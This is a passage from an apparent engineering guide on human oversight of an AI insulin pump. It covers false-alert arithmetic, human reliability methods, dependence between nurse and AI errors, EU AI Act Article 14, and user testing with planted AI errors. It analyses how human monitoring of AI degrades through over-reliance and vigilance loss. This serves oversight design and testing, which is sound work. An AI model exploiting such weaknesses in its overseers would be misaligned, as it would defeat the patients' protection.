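Teams also need measured times to put in the table. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has begun to analyse research on how widely task times vary, but its published tables contain only a small part of the data it has collected, and times from a control room are a poor guide to times on a hospital ward. Timing nurses in a simulated ward would be better, provided they don't know when the alarm will sound. Systems can be certified with untested assumptions about reaction time, as the Boeing 737 MAX was with assumptions about its pilots.

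### How many alerts are true

Suppose the pump forecasts each patient's blood sugar once an hour, and a dangerous fall follows 1% of these forecasts. The pump flags 90% of the falls (a sensitivity of 0.90) and stays silent on 95% of the other forecasts (a specificity of 0.95).

In 10,000 checks there are 100 real falls, and the pump flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 safe checks, which is 495 false alerts. Only 90 of the 585 alerts are true, or about 15%. As a formula:

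share of alerts that are true = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The base rate is the share of checks that come before a real fall. The next table shows the effect of changing one or more of the three inputs.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Base rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share true | Falls missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
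| 1.00 | 0.95 | 1% | 100 | 495 | 17% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% | 20 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% | 50 |

Perfect sensitivity barely changes the share of alerts that are true, because nearly all the false ones come from the large number of safe checks. Higher specificity raises that share much more, but in the third row the team achieves it by accepting twice as many missed falls. The last row shows the effect of using the pump only on higher-risk patients.

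On a ward with 20 pumps, the first row means about 28 alerts a day, of which 24 are false. At five minutes each, the false alerts take up two hours of nursing time. They also change the task. In the HTA, the nurse responds to an alarm, but when most alerts are false, the nurse has to judge which ones deserve a response. If each alert is independent of the last, the chance that six in a row are all false is more than a third. A nurse may then reasonably finish a dressing before walking over, but that delay uses up part of the time budget.

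*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring an AI as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something has gone wrong. The nurse, like the pump, therefore has a sensitivity and a specificity. Suppose the nurse acts on 90% of the true alerts and correctly dismisses 80% of the false ones. The nurse then treats 81 of the original 100 falls and acts on only 99 of the 495 false alerts. But 19 falls go untreated, because the nurse dismisses 9 in addition to the 10 that the pump failed to flag. The pump's sensitivity doesn't account for those 9, so the team needs a sensitivity requirement for the joint system as well as for the pump.

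### Estimating how often the nurse will fail

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates the probability that a person fails at a defined task. It developed in the nuclear industry, where engineers already had failure rates for pumps and valves and wanted comparable figures for operators. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limitations.

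One of the quicker methods is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985. The analyst matches the task to one of nine generic types, each with a nominal error probability, and then chooses from a list of 38 adverse conditions those that apply. Each condition has a maximum factor by which it can multiply the error probability. The analyst then weights each chosen condition from 0 to 1 for how strongly it applies in this case.

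error probability = nominal probability × [(effect − 1) × weight + 1], with one such bracket for each condition

With a weight of 0 the bracket equals 1 and changes nothing. With a weight of 1 the condition has its full effect.

In step 5.2, for example, the nurse chooses an insulin rate by hand after an alarm. The closest generic task type is probably shifting a system to a new state by following procedures, with some checking. Its nominal error probability is 0.003. The effects below come from *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016), and the weights are invented.

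| Condition | Effect | Weight | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse has rarely done this | 17 | 0.1 | (17 − 1) × 0.1 + 1 | 2.6 |
| Time is short | 11 | 0.2 | (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 | 3.0 |
| Other patients distract the nurse | 4 | 0.5 | (4 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 | 2.5 |

The estimate is 0.003 × 2.6 × 3.0 × 2.5 = 0.0585, or about one wrong rate in every 17 attempts. If regular practice removed the unfamiliarity altogether, the estimate would fall to 2.3%. If the alarm came at three in the morning, when human reliability is lowest according to Bell and Williams, it could rise to 14%. A team can use such comparisons to decide what to fix first.

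The absolute figure is much less trustworthy. Raising the weight for unfamiliarity from 0.1 to 0.3 more than doubles it, to 13%, and two sensible analysts could easily differ by that much. The choice of task type matters even more. An analyst who classed the step as a complex task requiring a high level of skill would start from 0.16 and get 3.12, which would have to be capped at 1 because it is a probability. HEART also has a type for responding correctly to a system command with the help of an automated supervisory system. Its nominal probability is 0.00002, which gives an estimate of 0.04%. This type assumes that the automation interprets the situation accurately, but the nurse is stepping in because the pump could not control the blood sugar. A manufacturer could still argue for it, since the pump does supervise the patient automatically.

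Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 papers to check HEART's effects, and 180 met their standard for usable error data. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, revised six and added two, distraction and time of day. They left a condition unchanged if new evidence supported it or if they found no evidence against it, so some of the 32 still rest on research from before 1985. They also report a lack of data on tasks that mean little to the person doing them, and they expect technology to make such tasks more common. Watching a pump that nearly always gets the dose right may be one of these tasks.

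### Do two checkers multiply their reliabilities?

Teams often justify an imperfect AI by pointing out that a person checks the same thing. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes this argument about laboratory safety. An earlier benchmark had judged AI models unsafe for laboratories because they identified no more than 70% of hazards. Radpour objects that an accident requires both the AI and the researcher to miss the same hazard. If the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%, both miss 6% (0.20 × 0.30). If the researcher is tired and misses half, both miss 15%.

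The multiplication is correct only if the two miss hazards independently. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) makes a similar assumption about diagnosis: among patients with the same true condition, the AI's answer gives no information about the person's. The paper calls this a tractable baseline but acknowledges that it may fail in many real deployments.

Reliability analysts have dealt with this problem for decades, because two operators in a control room also influence each other. Alan Swain and H. Guttmann's Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), published in 1983, has five levels of dependence. Each has a formula for the chance that the second check fails when the first has already failed. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) lists all five formulas, in which *k* is the chance that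 the second checker would fail independently of the first.

THERP deals with human actions, so applying it to an AI goes beyond its intended use, but the arithmetic still applies. In the third column below, the AI checks first and the person second, so *k* is 0.20. In the last column, the person checks first, so *k* is 0.30.

| Dependence | Chance that the second check also fails | Both miss, AI first | Both miss, person first |
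|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 6% | 6% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) ÷ 20 | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) ÷ 7 | 9.4% | 8% |
| High | (1 + *k*) ÷ 2 | 18% | 13% |
| Complete | 1 | 30% | 20% |

At high dependence with the AI first, the person misses 60% of the hazards the AI missed, so the pair misses 0.30 × 0.60, or 18%. That is only two percentage points below the 20% the person would miss alone. At complete dependence the pair misses 30%, which is worse than the person working alone. This can happen only if the AI has made the person worse at spotting hazards, since someone who kept looking as before would still catch 80%.

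Each formula between zero and complete dependence is a weighted average of those two extremes. The weight on certain failure is 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. With these miss rates, the pair does worse than the person alone once that weight exceeds 58%.

Over-reliance produces this kind of dependence even in conscientious staff. A nurse with several patients cannot watch every pump, so it makes sense to go where an alarm is sounding. When a pump misses a problem, it stays silent and its screen shows a steady trend, so the nurse looks elsewhere just when a second check would matter. The 20% in Radpour's example is an assumed miss rate for a researcher working without AI, and it may not hold for someone who has a reason not to look because of the AI's output. A newer dependency model from the NRC fits this case better than a choice among five levels of dependence,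 because it requires the analyst to work out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action.

Some dependence would remain even if the nurse ignored the pump entirely, because a patient with unusual reactions to insulin may lead both to make errors. The value of a human check lies in what *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* calls "broken leg" cases, in which the person knows something that exposes the AI's error, as when the nurse knows that someone has switched off the feed.

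Radpour calls correlated errors "the most dangerous regime", but maintains that an AI's errors stay largely uncorrelated with lapses of human attention when the AI only gives advice. The paper does not measure that correlation, but it cites a clinical study in which doctors' diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% with AI support. That is good evidence that pairing can help, but it doesn't establish independence, since the table shows a small benefit even at high dependence. Radpour also treats false alarms as mere friction, but on a ward where 85% of alerts are false, nurses have a reason to stop listening, which creates the dependence that Radpour needs to rule out.

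The last column of the table suggests having the person judge first as a remedy. The AI then cannot influence that judgement, and even complete dependence leaves the pair no worse than the person alone. A nurse cannot work out every dose before the pump does, but at a few fixed times in each shift they could write down the rate they expect before looking at the pump's.

The team can also avoid assuming independence by requiring nurses to find at least 80% of the problems the pump has missed. To test this, the team plants misses in a simulation. If 14 nurses each face one planted miss and all 14 find it, the team can be about 95% confident that the true rate in those conditions is at least 80%. Several measures of over-reliance work similarly.

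### How well the estimates match simulator data

Benchmark studies compare the predictions of reliability methods with what operators do in a simulator. Citing one such study, based on nuclear accident scenarios, Bell and Williams report that HEART's quick assessments "broadly correlate with known data" and give insights equivalent to those of more complicated methods. They report this in one sentence, without figures, and Williams invented HEART. Correlation is also a low standard for setting requirements, because a method could rank ten tasks in the right order while putting every error probability ten times too low.

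THERP's dependence levels have even less support. Yang and Park report that THERP assigned the values without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park estimated dependence from experiments in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. In eight example pairs of actions, dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, while THERP's low and moderate levels are 5% and 14%.

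These estimates are preliminary. Each pair comes from only 12 to 16 students, and in one of the pairs at 100%, only two students failed the first action, and both then failed the second. All eight examples include at least one student who failed both actions, so they leave out any pairs in which a first failure had no effect. The researchers used students because professional operators rarely made errors on the simplified simulator. The results are still a reason not to choose "low" by default, but they cover only human errors that follow other human errors, so they can't be used to estimate how strongly a nurse's errors depend on a pump's.

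AI adds further difficulties. In *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) draw on their own experience and on interviews to point out that reliability methods have fixed lists of task types and conditions, with no place for an AI. An analyst could count the pump as part of the equipment's design, as a source of complexity or as a gap in training, but the effects in the tables predate such systems. Analysts are also unlikely to understand fully how the AI will behave, and if it keeps learning, the analysis soon goes out of date.

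Skogstad and colleagues worry most about gradual change. As people come to trust a system, they react more slowly and become less likely to take control, until the official supervisor is no longer supervising. They warn that analysts could easily overestimate people who rarely act but have to take over in an emergency. For the pump, growing trust would lengthen the first stage of the time budget and increase the dependence between nurse and pump, even if the equipment stayed the same. The hospital would have to measure both again after some months of use.

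### Requirements for AI that fails outside its training

The pump's sensitivity of 0.90 is an average over the patients in its test data. Engineers call an AI brittle if its performance collapses on cases only slightly different from those it learned from. According to *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (Cummings, 2023), when requirements overestimate such a system, people have to step in unexpectedly, possibly without the time or resources to do so. Cummings calls this a "latent functionality gap".

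The main example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's designers had decided not to alert the safety driver when the vision system struggled to identify an object. They also gave the car no way to detect that the driver was distracted. Cummings attributes the death directly to these two decisions, and argues that nobody had recognised alerting the driver or detecting distraction as an important requirement.

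Cummings lists 14 considerations for requirements. Designers should find out when and where the AI is brittle, which new tasks this creates for people, and how time pressure will affect their decisions. They should also map the limits of both the people and the AI, and make those limits known. The list is a research agenda and includes no procedure for meeting it, but a team can turn parts of it into numbers for the pump:

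- The manufacturer states the pump's limits as ranges that a nurse can check, such as the patient's weight, the dose of steroids and the longest acceptable gap in sensor readings.
- On recordings from patients outside those ranges, the pump recognises at least 95% within five minutes and alerts the nurse.
- After that alert, the pump holds a rate that stays safe for at least 23 minutes, the time the nurse's response and the treatment need.
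- After any software change that could affect doses or alarms, the manufacturer repeats the tests with nurses as well as the tests of the model.

The third requirement covers only one patient. All the pumps on a ward run the same software, so an unusual batch of sensors could make several of them hand over at the same time. In the earlier time budget, the nurse spends ten minutes at the first bed, but the second patient's margin is only seven minutes. The hospital therefore needs a second nurse within reach, or the pumps have to give more warning.

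The second requirement leaves 5% of the recorded cases undetected, along with any kind of patient that nobody thought to record. The team needs to cover these cases with a check that doesn't depend on the pump detecting its own limits, such as a blood sample at fixed intervals. If a wrong rate would take two hours to harm a patient, a sample every hour gives the nurse at least one chance to catch it. However, an early sample may still look normal, and a late one may leave too little time to act. Sampling every 45 minutes would be safer but would take up more of the nursing time that the pump was meant to save.

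### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but sets no numerical criteria for it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The overseers must be able to do five things, paraphrased in the first column of the table below.

The duty does not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the full text of that law. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that the later date covers medical devices, which would include the insulin pump. A pump already on the market by then would be exempt unless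 its design later changed significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

The Commission may also limit the duty for some products whose own safety laws offer equal protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. Technical standards could eventually supply more detail, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, has appeared.

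According to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), compliance tests will probably range from checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that the pump has a stop button, while an experiment would show whether a nurse with three other patients presses it in time. Task analysis helps with such experiments because it identifies the step at which the nurse needs each ability. The measures here are illustrative, and meeting them would not by itself prove compliance.

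| What the overseer must be able to do | Task | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | 4.1, 4.2 | Nurses recognise at least 9 in 10 patients who fall outside the pump's stated limits |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | 4.2 | Nurses find at least 80% of the problems that the pump misses |
| Interpret its output correctly | 5.2 | At least 95% of nurses can tell a forecast from a measured reading |
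| Decide not to use it, or override it | 4.2, 5.2 | Nurses correct at least 90% of wrong doses and leave at least 90% of right ones alone |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | 5 | In 95% of alarms for falling blood sugar, a nurse stops the insulin and gives glucose within 15 minutes |

The second measure is stricter than the law. Article 14 requires that overseers can remain aware of over-reliance, and a nurse could pass a written test on the subject and still miss most of the pump's errors. The problem in the fifth row is that an insulin pump has no state that stays safe indefinitely. Stopping the insulin protects a patient whose blood sugar is falling, but it will eventually climb too high if nobody restarts the infusion. A requirement for the stop button therefore needs a second time limit, on how long the infusion may stay off before the pump calls the nurse back.

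## Testing the system with its users

The requirements for the insulin pump set out what nurses should be able to do with it. The team has to watch nurses use the pump to find out whether they can do these things. It usually starts with rough, cheap tests and works towards realistic ones, because redrawing a sketch costs much less than changing a finished pump. The details of the pump tests below are illustrative.

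### From walkthrough to live use

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert walkthrough | Specialists and a few nurses go through the task analysis with drawings of the screens | Missing steps, confusing labels, information that arrives too late | What a busy nurse would do |
| Wizard of Oz | A hidden person plays the AI | Whether the division of work suits nurses, before anyone has built the AI | How nurses cope with the real AI's errors |
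| Formative tests | A few nurses try a prototype, then the team changes it and repeats the test | Problems that affect many users, and whether a change removed them | Whether the finished design is safe |
| Simulation with working professionals | Nurses run a mock ward with several patients and interruptions | Response times, missed alarms, poor handovers | Habits that form over months |
| Summative test | Nurses new to the pump use the finished version, and the team has fixed the pass criteria in advance | Whether users can do the critical tasks, and which design faults remain | That errors are rare |
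| Supervised live use | Nurses use the pump on a few real patients while a second clinician checks each dose | Conditions that the simulation left out | How nurses behave once nobody is checking |

The team runs formative tests to improve the design and a summative test to show that the finished design is safe to use. During a formative test, the person running it can stop a nurse to ask what a symbol seems to mean, but in a summative test that question would give the nurse help they wouldn't get on the ward. If the team changes the pump after the summative test, it has to test the changed part again with new nurses.

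Developers like Wizard of Oz tests partly because they are cheap. Preston and colleagues describe a project that used the method to prototype decision tools for air traffic control with less time and money. The method is a poor guide to how nurses will react to the AI's timing, though, because a clinician playing the pump may hesitate over an odd dose, whereas the software would change the dose at once.

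Before live use, the hospital can run the pump silently, so that it calculates doses for real patients while nurses continue to set them by hand. This exposes doses that clinicians would reject, but it cannot show how well nurses supervise the pump, because they do not see its output. During live use, having a second clinician check every dose protects the patient, but it also changes the nurse's behaviour. A nurse who knows about the second check may be less careful.

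### A summative test for the pump

The team recruits 30 intensive care nurses who had no part in the design. Half are permanent staff, and half are agency nurses who cover shifts in units they barely know. The US Food and Drug Administration suggests at least 15 people for each distinct group of users. Every nurse gets the training the hospital plans to give, then waits a week before the test, because few nurses will use the pump on a patient straight after training.

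Each nurse looks after three simulated patients. The scenarios come from the earlier analyses.

| Scenario | Source | Success |
|---|---|---|
| A. The pump gives too little insulin to a patient with sepsis. The trend looks steady and no alarm sounds, but the notes ask for tighter control. | Failure analysis: a wrong answer that looks right | The nurse questions the dose within 30 minutes |
| B. The pump makes a large but correct change of dose. | The requirement to leave right doses alone | The nurse lets it continue |
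| C. The line has come loose, and the pump sounds its alarm at the highest rate. | Operations sequence diagram | The nurse pauses the infusion before reconnecting the line |
| D. The nurse returns control to the pump after the leak. | STPA | The nurse first marks the period of the leak |
| E. The feed has stopped and the alarm sounds, but the forecast wrongly shows the blood sugar recovering by itself. | Time budget and goal-directed task analysis | The nurse stops the insulin and gives glucose within 15 minutes |

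Scenarios A and E contain planted AI errors. The test pump replays them from a recording, so every nurse sees the same error at the same point. Where possible, the team takes the errors from the model's failures on patient records, because errors that engineers invent may be easier to spot. Scenario A always comes first, after 40 minutes of normal operation, because a nurse who has just caught one error will look for more.

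Scenario A tests the requirement that nurses find at least 80% of the problems the pump misses. The pump passes if no more than two of the 30 nurses miss the error. If only 80% of such nurses would notice it, a result that good would occur about 4% of the time, so a pass gives the team more than 95% confidence that the true figure is higher. However, the pump can easily fail even if it meets the requirement. It would fail 59% of the time if 90% of nurses would notice the error, and 19% of the time if 95% would. A team that wants a good chance of passing has to aim for a rate well above 80% or test more nurses.

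For C, D and E, the team also investigates every failure that could seriously harm a patient. After the last scenario, an interviewer plays the nurse the recording and asks what they saw, what they thought was happening and what they expected next. The interviewer waits until then because asking straight after each failure would reveal that the pump makes mistakes, although the nurse's memories would be fresher. The interviewer asks the same questions about near misses and about successes that look lucky.

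Suppose two nurses in scenario E wait too long because they mistook the forecast for a measured reading. The team should change the display and test it again, because recording the delay as "nurse error" would leave the next nurse with the same screen. But if a nurse waited because the mannequin wasn't sweating as a real patient would have been, the fault lies partly in the simulation. The team has to repeat the scenario with a better cue before it can count the result for or against the system.

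### What a small test can reveal

Suppose a problem affects a share *p* of all nurses. The chance that one nurse does not have it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* nurses has it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the problem at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a problem affects 10% of nurses, the chance that at least one of 15 nurses encounters it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. The last column of the next table gives the upper limit on the true failure rate, at 95% confidence, if no nurse fails. For 15 nurses, the limit is 18%, the failure rate *p* at which all 15 would succeed only 5% of the time.

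| Nurses | Chance of seeing a 1% problem | 5% problem | 10% problem | 20% problem | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% | 67% | 45% |
| 15 | 14% | 54% | 79% | 96% | 18% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 96% | over 99% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 1% |

A small test is good at finding design faults because a bad design tends to cause many people to make the same mistake. If a fifth of nurses misread a label, a test with 15 nurses will almost certainly reveal the problem. Rare slips require a much larger test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one nurse in 1,000 makes a dangerous mistake, the team would have to test 2,995 nurses without a failure. The HEART estimate in the previous section was about one wrong rate in every 17 attempts. If that is right, there is a 40% chance that none of the 15 nurses would make this mistake,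 and the manufacturer could report a perfect result.

Repeating the task with the same nurses does not solve this. Fifteen nurses who each run 20 infusions produce 300 results, but each nurse's 19 repeat attempts add little information about how many nurses misunderstand the forecast. The formula also holds only if the observers recognise the problem whenever it occurs. If they recognise it half the time, a problem that affects 10% of nurses is as hard to detect as one that affects 5%, and the chance of finding it with 15 nurses falls from 79% to 54%.

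### Measuring success, time and situation awareness

Task success is the easiest measure to defend, provided that the team defined success beforehand. Response time is harder to defend because the time budget depends on how long the slowest 5% of nurses take, and a small test provides little evidence about them. In a test with 15 nurses, there is a 46% chance that none of them would be that slow. The team would need 59 nurses to be 95% confident of including at least one who was.

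Neither measure explains why a nurse failed. For that, the team can use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. The person running the test freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the screens and asks questions at each of the three levels of situation awareness:

- **Perception:** is the patient's feed running?
- **Understanding:** is the patient responding to insulin?
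- **Anticipation:** where will the blood sugar be in an hour at this rate?

The team then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. The questions have to come from a detailed task analysis, so a team can't just reuse questions written for another product.

*Measuring Situation Awareness*, which draws together 14 earlier reviews, reports that SAGAT detected a difference researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies. Among the 64 that used it as intended, with enough participants and real freezes, the figure was 94%. This is better evidence than most human factors measures have, but it depends on the researchers having been right to expect a difference. The support is weaker in healthcare, where *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* rates the evidence for several clinical versions as moderate to very low in quality.

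Researchers disagree more about whether people with good situation awareness perform better. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, reported an average correlation of 0.46 between SAGAT scores and performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object that Endsley's averages included only results that were statistically significant or nearly so. This rule excluded about half of the results reported in the 38 papers they re-examined. Restoring those results lowered the correlation across the different measures of situation awareness from 0.46 to 0.29. A wider analysis led by Bakdash, covering 678 results from 77 papers, found a correlation of 0.26, with a plausible range for individual results from −0.15 to 0.60.

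A correlation of 0.26 means that awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance. A pump display that raises SAGAT scores may therefore make little difference to how many nurses find the loose line. Designers can still use SAGAT to identify which part of the screen to change, for example if most nurses know the blood sugar but not whether the feed is running.

Freezing might also disturb the work it measures. Reviews have reached different conclusions about this, although in one of them, none of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT harmed performance. On the pump, the questions may matter more than the interruption, because a nurse who has just answered a question about the feed will probably go and look at it. The team should therefore keep freezes out of the runs with planted errors and use different nurses for those runs.

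Asking nurses to rate their own awareness is easier but much less informative. A nurse who never noticed the error in scenario A has no reason to give a low rating. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, most studies found no significant correlation between the most popular self-rating scale and tests such as SAGAT. The ratings may reflect confidence, and people tend to rate their awareness higher after doing well.

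### Measuring workload

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which researchers at NASA and San Jose State University built from ratings in 16 experiments. After a task, the nurse rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, each on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of five. In the original version, the nurse also compares the six scales in pairs to give each a weight. Researchers later found that the weights made little difference, so most now take the plain average.

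In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) tested the workload index on 98 people who typed with a keyboard that steps through its keys until the user picks one. The hard version needed about twice as many steps per letter as the easy one, but its average workload score was 48, compared with 52 for the easy version, a difference that could be due to chance. The scores correlated only weakly with typing speed (−0.23).

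In *Cognitive Analyses for Interface Design Using Dual N-Back Tasks*, by Arana-De las Casas, De la Riva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), the index did separate low, medium and high workload, even with only ten students. An important difference is that each student did all three levels, whereas each person in the typing experiment saw only one. Babaei and colleagues acknowledge that people without a reference task may give ratings that are insensitive to workload. It would therefore be sensible to have every nurse rate both the present pump and the new one, in varying order.

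Even then, a score of 80 doesn't mean a third more work than a score of 60. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings do not rise in even steps with workload. A low score isn't necessarily good either, because the pump could reduce workload most on quiet nights, when the lapses of attention that Bainbridge described are most likely.

### Measuring reliance and trust

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A single accuracy score cannot distinguish the two. Suppose two nurses each supervise a pump that gets 90 of 100 doses right. The first accepts every dose, so she catches none of the pump's errors and ends up with 90 right doses. The second corrects nine of the ten wrong doses but spoils nine of the right ones, so she also ends up with 90.

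Researchers score people's reliance on an AI separately for right and wrong advice. In a common design, the person answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then makes a final choice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four possible outcomes when either the person's first answer or the AI's answer is right, but not both.

| First answers | Person keeps their own | Person switches to the AI's |
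|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Person wrong, AI right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Each row gives one score, with formulas that appear in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023):

- relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)
- relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

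If the nurses were right and the pump wrong in 20 cases, and they kept their own answer in 14, their relative self-reliance is 70%. If the pump was right and they were wrong in another 40 cases, and they switched in 36, their relative AI reliance is 90%. An older measure, the switch fraction, is 42 switches in 60 disagreements, which combines six harmful switches with 36 helpful ones. For doses, researchers can also measure how far someone moves towards the advice. A nurse who first chose 2 units an hour, saw the pump recommend 4 and settled on 3 has moved halfway.

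These two scores leave out cases in which the nurse and the pump are both wrong from the start. The human check fails completely in those cases, so the team has to count them separately. Asking nurses for a first answer could make them rely on the pump less than they would on the ward, so in scenario A the team should ask for nothing in advance and only record whether the nurse challenges the dose.

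Many studies ask people how much they trust the system instead. The most widely used questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has 12 statements, one of which calls the system deceptive. The expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) points out that the developers tested single words, did not report how they turned those words into statements, and may never have tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the questionnaire biases answers towards the positive end. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024), Scharowski, Brühlmann and colleagues gave it to 1,485 people and found that the answers did not fit the single scale its developers had proposed. Trust and distrust were separate measures, so someone could score fairly high on both.

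Another weakness, as *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) notes, is that most studies ask about trust only once, at the end. In that paper, participants rated their trust after each of 40 trials, and the ratings show that people adjust it as they go. A final questionnaire would not show that a nurse trusted the pump completely until the alarm in scenario C.

A better questionnaire would still measure an attitude. Gutzwiller and colleagues accept that trust may not perfectly predict whether people rely on a system or respond to its alarms. A manufacturer who reports that nurses trust the pump has shown that they may be willing to use it, but they could still miss every error it makes.

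### Different teams find different problems

In 1998 the usability specialist Rolf Molich began the Comparative Usability Evaluation (CUE) studies, in which independent teams evaluate the same product. In the first, four teams examined a desktop calendar and reported 162 problems, only one of which was found by all four. In the fourth study, 17 experienced teams examined a New York hotel's website, nine by testing users and eight by expert review. They reported 340 problems, of which 205 were each reported by only one team. The teams that found these 205 rated 61 of them serious or critical. User testing and expert review gave practically the same results, so the use of expert review by some teams does not by itself explain the disagreement.

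Critics object that the teams were generally free to choose their own tasks, users and methods, so differences were inevitable. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collected 33 figures for agreement between evaluators. Agreement between two evaluators is the number of problems both found, divided by the total number of different problems they found. If each reports ten and four match, agreement is 4 out of 16, or 25%. The median was 27% overall and 59% in studies where the evaluators watched the same participants.

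Much of the disagreement thus comes from differences between the tests, but a good deal remains when people watch the same recordings. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) had 19 professionals analyse sessions with five users. The nine who watched moderated sessions each reported, on average, a third of the problems that the nine found together. They also disagreed about severity. Of the problems that more than one of them reported, 24% were rated critical by one analyst and minor by another.

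Hornbæk and Frøkjær give a different explanation. To measure agreement, someone has to decide whether "the nurse misread the forecast" and "the screen is too crowded" describe the same problem. When 50 novice evaluators and ten experts matched the same set of problems, they fundamentally disagreed about which ones were alike. Agreement figures therefore depend partly on who does the matching, and there may be no correct matching to compare it with.

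The pump's test is less exposed to this than a website review, because the team has already defined the tasks and what counts as success. Two people watching scenario C should agree on whether the nurse paused the infusion first. *Rent a Car in Just 0, 60, 240 or 1,217 Seconds?*, the report of the eighth CUE study, offers some support. In that study, 15 teams measured the usability of a car rental website, and those with similar approaches often got similar results.

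Analysts need much more judgement to decide what caused a failure and how severe it was. At least two analysts should review the recordings separately before comparing notes. Sauro argues that differing views can be a strength because the purpose is a better product, which is a good reason to use several analysts during formative tests. Because analysts differ, it is also unsafe after a summative test to treat one analyst's short list of remaining problems as complete.

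### Errors that nobody expects

Suppose the pump gives a dangerously wrong dose without an alarm once every 2,000 hours. A nurse who supervises one pump on 12-hour shifts would see such an error about once every 167 shifts. The team cannot wait that long, so it plants an error in the first hour of the test. But the nurses know that someone is watching, and many will guess that something will go wrong. If the team tells them to expect errors, they will watch even more closely.

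Scenario B gives some warning of this, because nurses who are suspicious of everything will catch more wrong doses but also override more right ones. If 29 of the 30 nurses catch the error in A and 12 of those 29 then reject the correct change in B, the result in A probably reflects the test more than the pump.

The team can reduce the effect by giving nurses plenty of other work and by describing the session as a study of the whole ward. The nurses agree beforehand that the team will hold back some details, and the team explains the full purpose afterwards. Only the first planted error is close to a surprise, so an afternoon with one nurse yields one good result.

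The team could estimate how much expectation matters by warning half the nurses and comparing the groups. But 15 nurses per group would be too few to show much. If 14 of the warned nurses caught the error and only 10 of the others did, the gap could still be due to chance.

The planted-error result is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often nurses will catch the error in practice. Nurses are alert in a simulation and will probably miss more errors on an ordinary night, so a failure counts heavily against the pump, and a pass is weaker evidence that it is safe. Better figures have to come from the ward, where 100 pumps in continuous use would produce about 438 such errors a year. The hospital can count the errors nurses missed only if it has another way to detect them, such as comparing regular blood samples with the pump's record.

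## Building the safety case and keeping it valid

By this stage the pump's team has a task analysis, several lists of possible failures, a time budget and test results from 30 nurses. The safety case uses this material to support a decision about whether a hospital can use the pump. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of infusion pumps, in its guidance, to submit a safety case for approval.

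### What a safety case contains

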